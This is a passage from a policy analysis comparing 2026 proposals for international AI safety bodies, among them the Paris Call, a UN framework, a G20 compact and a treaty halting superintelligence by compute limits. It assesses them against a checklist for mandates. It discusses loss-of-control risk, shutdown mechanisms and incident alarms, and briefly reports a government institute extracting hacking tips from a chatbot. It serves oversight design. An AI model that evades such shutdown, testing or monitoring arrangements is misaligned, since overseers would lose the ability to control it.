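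### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the declaration known as the Paris Call in Paris on 9 November. Unlike the Call for Control, it contains promises by developers as well as requests to them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

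The signatories also agreed to build their common evaluation framework on the work of the institutes' network. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The repository may be the most useful promise in the text, because anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies' results are missing.

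The first lists of signatories differ. The Canadian list had six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, while the Government.nl list had nine governments and nine companies. All the governments on the Canadian list except France had already backed the Call for Control. By 23 November, President Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX.

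Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Macron has suggested doing so by making agreement with the principles a condition of market access. If the EU did that, the Paris Call would affect Google and Meta whether or not they signed, but Macron cannot impose this condition on the EU on his own.

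### The UN framework and the Bridgetown Call to Action

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In other remarks there the same day, he asked them only to begin discussions. Governments that want to go slowly will probably quote the second request.

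Guterres wants a global AI safety framework that would give countries comparable assessments, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents, and more capacity to test AI in local conditions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). His envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it should help each country develop its own ways of evaluating and managing risks (Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). This sounds more like a shared manual than an organisation. Countries that have no rules would welcome a manual, but it would give nobody the job of checking a model or raising an alarm. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the framework's future depends on his successor, to whom he has promised to recommend the subject.

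The summit's other product, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, as Xinhua reported. Mia Mottley, the summit's host, said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, probably the Call for Control. Under the definitions used for core and supportive functions, the Call to Action is a supportive programme. It deserves funding as such, but a drafter should not count it as a mandate for a safety body.

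### Britain's plans

Britain signed neither text at its launch, but it has proposed the most specific date for an agreement of its own. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit that November. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* lists his four guardrails: humans must be able to step in if AI goes wrong, developers must be transparent, independent experts must have oversight, and "bad actors" must not get hold of the technology.

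The G20 has an advantage over the groups that signed the two calls, because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country can weaken the compact or block it. The summit falls in the month when Guterres's year ends. The same diplomats may spend 2027 negotiating similar texts at the UN and the G20, and a government that dislikes one could say it is waiting for the other.

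Chatham House, a London think tank, wants Britain to drive coordination among middle powers and take a leading role in AI security. Its October comment notes that British ministers are considering a law that would require reports of serious AI incidents. The plan is sensible about who should lead but has much less detail on what they should build. Britain would help most by passing the reporting law first, since other countries could then copy its text.

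### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argue for stopping progress towards AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. They think developers are not on track to make such systems safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

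Their agreement would start with the United States and China as the only members of an Executive Council and add other countries over time. It would sort training runs by the total number of calculations:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, it would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, it would be free of controls.

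The ban would begin at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU presumes a model may pose systemic risks. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce this, governments would locate AI chips and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. The number is so low because it has to limit how much training an unmonitored cluster can do. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a common training precision, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit but four years to reach the upper one. Anyone cheating would need many such clusters working together, which are easier to detect. The treaty would also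 ban some research, because better algorithms would let people do more with fewer calculations.

Scher and colleagues' design is far more complete than the other proposals, with a draft treaty text and a staged path towards it. They openly acknowledge that the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

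The treaty's proponents admit that the political will for a halt does not exist. The treaty would also make a poor mandate for a safety body because a halt, like chip control, could drive away the states whose reports the body needs. But if governments decided on a halt, they would need much of what a safety body can build beforehand, including trusted evaluators and tested ways of checking chips.

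### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Core functions | Powers | Whom it binds | Backers | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Standards, verification, incident reports, convening states | None yet | Nobody | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | The institution, its thresholds and its budget |
| Paris Call | Common evaluation, test results, early warning | None | Signatories, by promise only | 18 leaders and 11 AI companies' heads, by Macron's count | Enforcement, and whether to create a cooperation mechanism |
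| Guterres's framework | Comparable assessments, lessons from incidents | "Independent and credible oversight" | Nobody yet | The UN Secretary-General | Who oversees whom |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | None directly; mostly capacity building | None | Nobody | The summit, hosted by Barbados and the UN | Donors |
| Manchester compact | Transparency and expert oversight | None yet | G20 members, if they agree | Britain | Nearly everything except the date |
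| Chatham House's plan | Security work and coordination | None | Nobody | A think tank | The forum and its tasks |
| Halt treaty | Limits on training, strict verification | Bans, inspections, control of chips | All parties, and in practice others through pressure | Researchers | How it would get political support |

Only one of the proposals would grant strong powers, and no government backs it. Those with many backers would grant few powers. None provides an official who can raise an alarm. The Call for Control has the most useful list of tasks, and companies that would have to carry out some of them have signed the Paris Call. Merging these two texts would be better than negotiating a third.

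### What Washington and Beijing want

The US government's objection to global governance of AI is partly about sovereignty. Michael Kratsios gave another reason in the Security Council, quoted in IPS Journal: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." President Trump treats beating China in AI as a top priority for security and the economy. AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that he called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX".

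Kratsios's point about understanding is a reason to fund research and testing, which a safety body would do. But his own government gives the American institute that tests AI only about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The argument about the race is more serious. A company that waits for international approval may lose ground to one that does not, and no American president will accept a rule that slows only American companies.

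Still, the United States has rejected less than its officials have suggested in speeches. It belongs to the institutes' network and agreed to an incident channel with China, and its Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting, although it did not sign. It seems willing to share information as long as nobody else can tell American companies what to do. A drafter who wants American participation should therefore begin with incident reports and warnings, and use those names for them.

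China supports global AI governance, at least in principle, and wants the UN at its centre. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies.

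This position serves China's own interests, because a forum with many developing countries would give it allies against American controls on chip exports. Its complaint about concentration is also fair, since most countries have no say over systems that can get into their computers. But supporting a global body commits China to little until that body imposes requirements, and China was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Whether it lets foreign evaluators examine an unreleased Chinese model will be a better test of its commitment.

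### What a body could do without them

A body that neither joins would have no authority over most frontier developers, but Britain has learned a lot about their models with the developers' consent. In April 2026 its AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has about 100 staff and found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. It once got hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The companies used its results to strengthen their systems.

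Without the two host states, a body could still test released models, write standards, collect reports from victims and warn its members. It could also make agreements with willing companies, as the Paris signatories did with OpenAI and Anthropic while the companies' government stayed out. It could not force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, find a hidden training run or make a company stop an agent. Washington's order withholding models from Britain showed that even willing companies may have to refuse access.

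The European Union is the main exception, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there. If EU regulators adopted the body's tests, American developers would have to take them into account. The body would then depend heavily on one member, the EU, and on how far the EU was prepared to go in a trade dispute with the United States.

The treaty banning landmines is both an encouraging precedent and a warning. Canada invited states to negotiate it in October 1996, and 122 signed it 14 months later, without the United States, Russia or China. Under the treaty, members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined. Rules that limit only their own members can collapse when those members feel threatened. A shared warning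 service is less exposed to this risk, since members give up nothing they would want back in a crisis.

### One body, an older one with new tasks, or several

Giving new tasks to an existing body sounds quickest, but each candidate has members who could object to an alarm function. The United States belongs to the institutes' network and the OECD, and the UN Panel would need new terms from the General Assembly. The network does have testers, the Panel has scientists and the OECD has an incident form. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) also describes older UN tools, such as UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and a method for assessing whether a country is ready to use AI.

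In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) argued that only a distributed system can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand it until every function is covered. This is the strongest argument for a network, but it depends on that coverage. Nobody yet performs the alarm function, and existing bodies have no obvious reason to volunteer for it.

A new body could take it on, but new bodies are known for being slow to create. A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal disagrees and cites two that governments founded quickly. In both cases, members focused on the problem and on what the organisation had to do, instead of spending years on communiqués.

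The International Energy Agency (IEA) was a response to the oil embargo that Arab producers began in October 1973. Sixteen importing countries signed its founding agreement 13 months later. Each had to hold emergency stocks of oil, at first enough to replace 60 days of imports. If supplies to the group fell by 7%, members would cut consumption and share the available oil, unless a large majority voted against doing so.

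That voting rule would suit an AI alarm, because members can stop a response only by acting together, not by delaying. The IEA's trigger worked less well. Oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, but the sharing system did not start because the overall shortage stayed below 7%. An AI body that could meet only when a model crossed a fixed score might miss a disaster in the same way.

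The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering. The G7 summit in Paris created it in July 1989, with 16 members, and it issued 40 recommendations nine months later. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Members review each other's laws and supervision, and the FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks are then more cautious about doing business with those countries. IMF researchers estimated in 2021 that being put on one of these lists, the "grey list", reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

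An AI body could publish a list of countries that refuse outside testing or fail to report incidents, similar to the grey list kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Such a list would hurt small economies most. The FATF has grey-listed Türkiye and South Africa but never the United States or China, and hospitals cannot avoid American AI as easily as banks can avoid a small country's financial system.

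Both bodies began with few members and a narrow task, and both had strong American support. An AI body would probably lack that support, so 13 months would be an optimistic target. At the current rate of progress, the tasks that models can do would grow about ninefold in that time.

The IEA and the FATF each have their own members and rules but share the OECD's administration in Paris, so governments did not have to build either organisation from nothing. China joined the FATF in 2007 and India in 2010, though neither is in the OECD. Governments therefore have options between creating an entirely new body and using an existing one.

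Founders should create a small new body, hosted by an existing organisation, to handle incident reports and alarms. The UN Panel can keep writing assessments, and the institutes' network can keep writing tests. A single organisation with all four functions would be tidier, but its founders would have to settle arguments about inspections before it could issue any warnings.

### A checklist, applied to the Call for Control

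The table lists twelve questions to ask of any proposed mandate and summarizes a good answer to each. The last column applies the questions to the Call for Control.

| Question | A good answer | The Call for Control |
|---|---|---|
| Which core functions will the body perform? | A closed list | **Partly.** Standards, help with verification and convening states |
| What can it require, and from whom? | A specific duty for each function | **Missing.** No duties |
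| Does it cover models before release? | Access before a model runs unsupervised inside the company | **Partly.** Testing before deployment, but no mention of internal use |
| Who reports incidents, to whom and by when? | A short report to a named authority within three days of a reasonable suspicion | **Partly.** Shared reports of serious incidents, without a definition, recipient or deadline |
| Who sets capability thresholds and updates them? | Governments choose the dangers; experts revise the tests within months | **Missing.** Thresholds without an author or level |
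| Who can raise an alarm, and what follows? | A named official, several levels, agreed duties | **Partly.** A meeting of states, and nothing on who calls it |
| What if a host state refuses access? | Reasons in confidence, and a public note that the model is untested | **Missing** |
| What protects experts from pressure? | Fixed appointments and a right to publish | **Partly.** Independent evaluators with "sufficient access" |
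| Who pays? | Membership dues and a levy on developers | **Missing** |
| Who may see dangerous results? | Levels of secrecy that expire | **Missing.** A general wish for transparency |
| Which tasks stay with existing bodies? | One lead organisation for each task | **Partly.** "Existing international mechanisms", none of them named |
| When does it start, and when do members review it? | A start date, and reviews that cannot end the mandate by default | **Missing** |

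The Call answers six of the questions in part and none in full. The questions are a harsh standard for a one-page appeal meant to get 22 leaders to agree on a direction. The gaps still show what its supporters would have to negotiate next. Most of them concern powers, money and refusal, where governments are most likely to disagree.

The supporters can begin without all twelve answers. They could replace the promise to "explore" an institution with a commitment such as: "By June 2027 the signatories will open an alert centre, hosted by an existing organisation and funded by their dues. Each government will send it a first report within two days of learning of a serious incident. Its duty officer may ask any developer that has signed an agreement with the centre to search its records and answer within six hours."

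Those three sentences cover the start date, the money, the host and an initial set of duties. They leave out thresholds and inspections, which would take longer to agree on. A host state could still stop a developer from answering, so the centre would need the right to tell its members when this happens.
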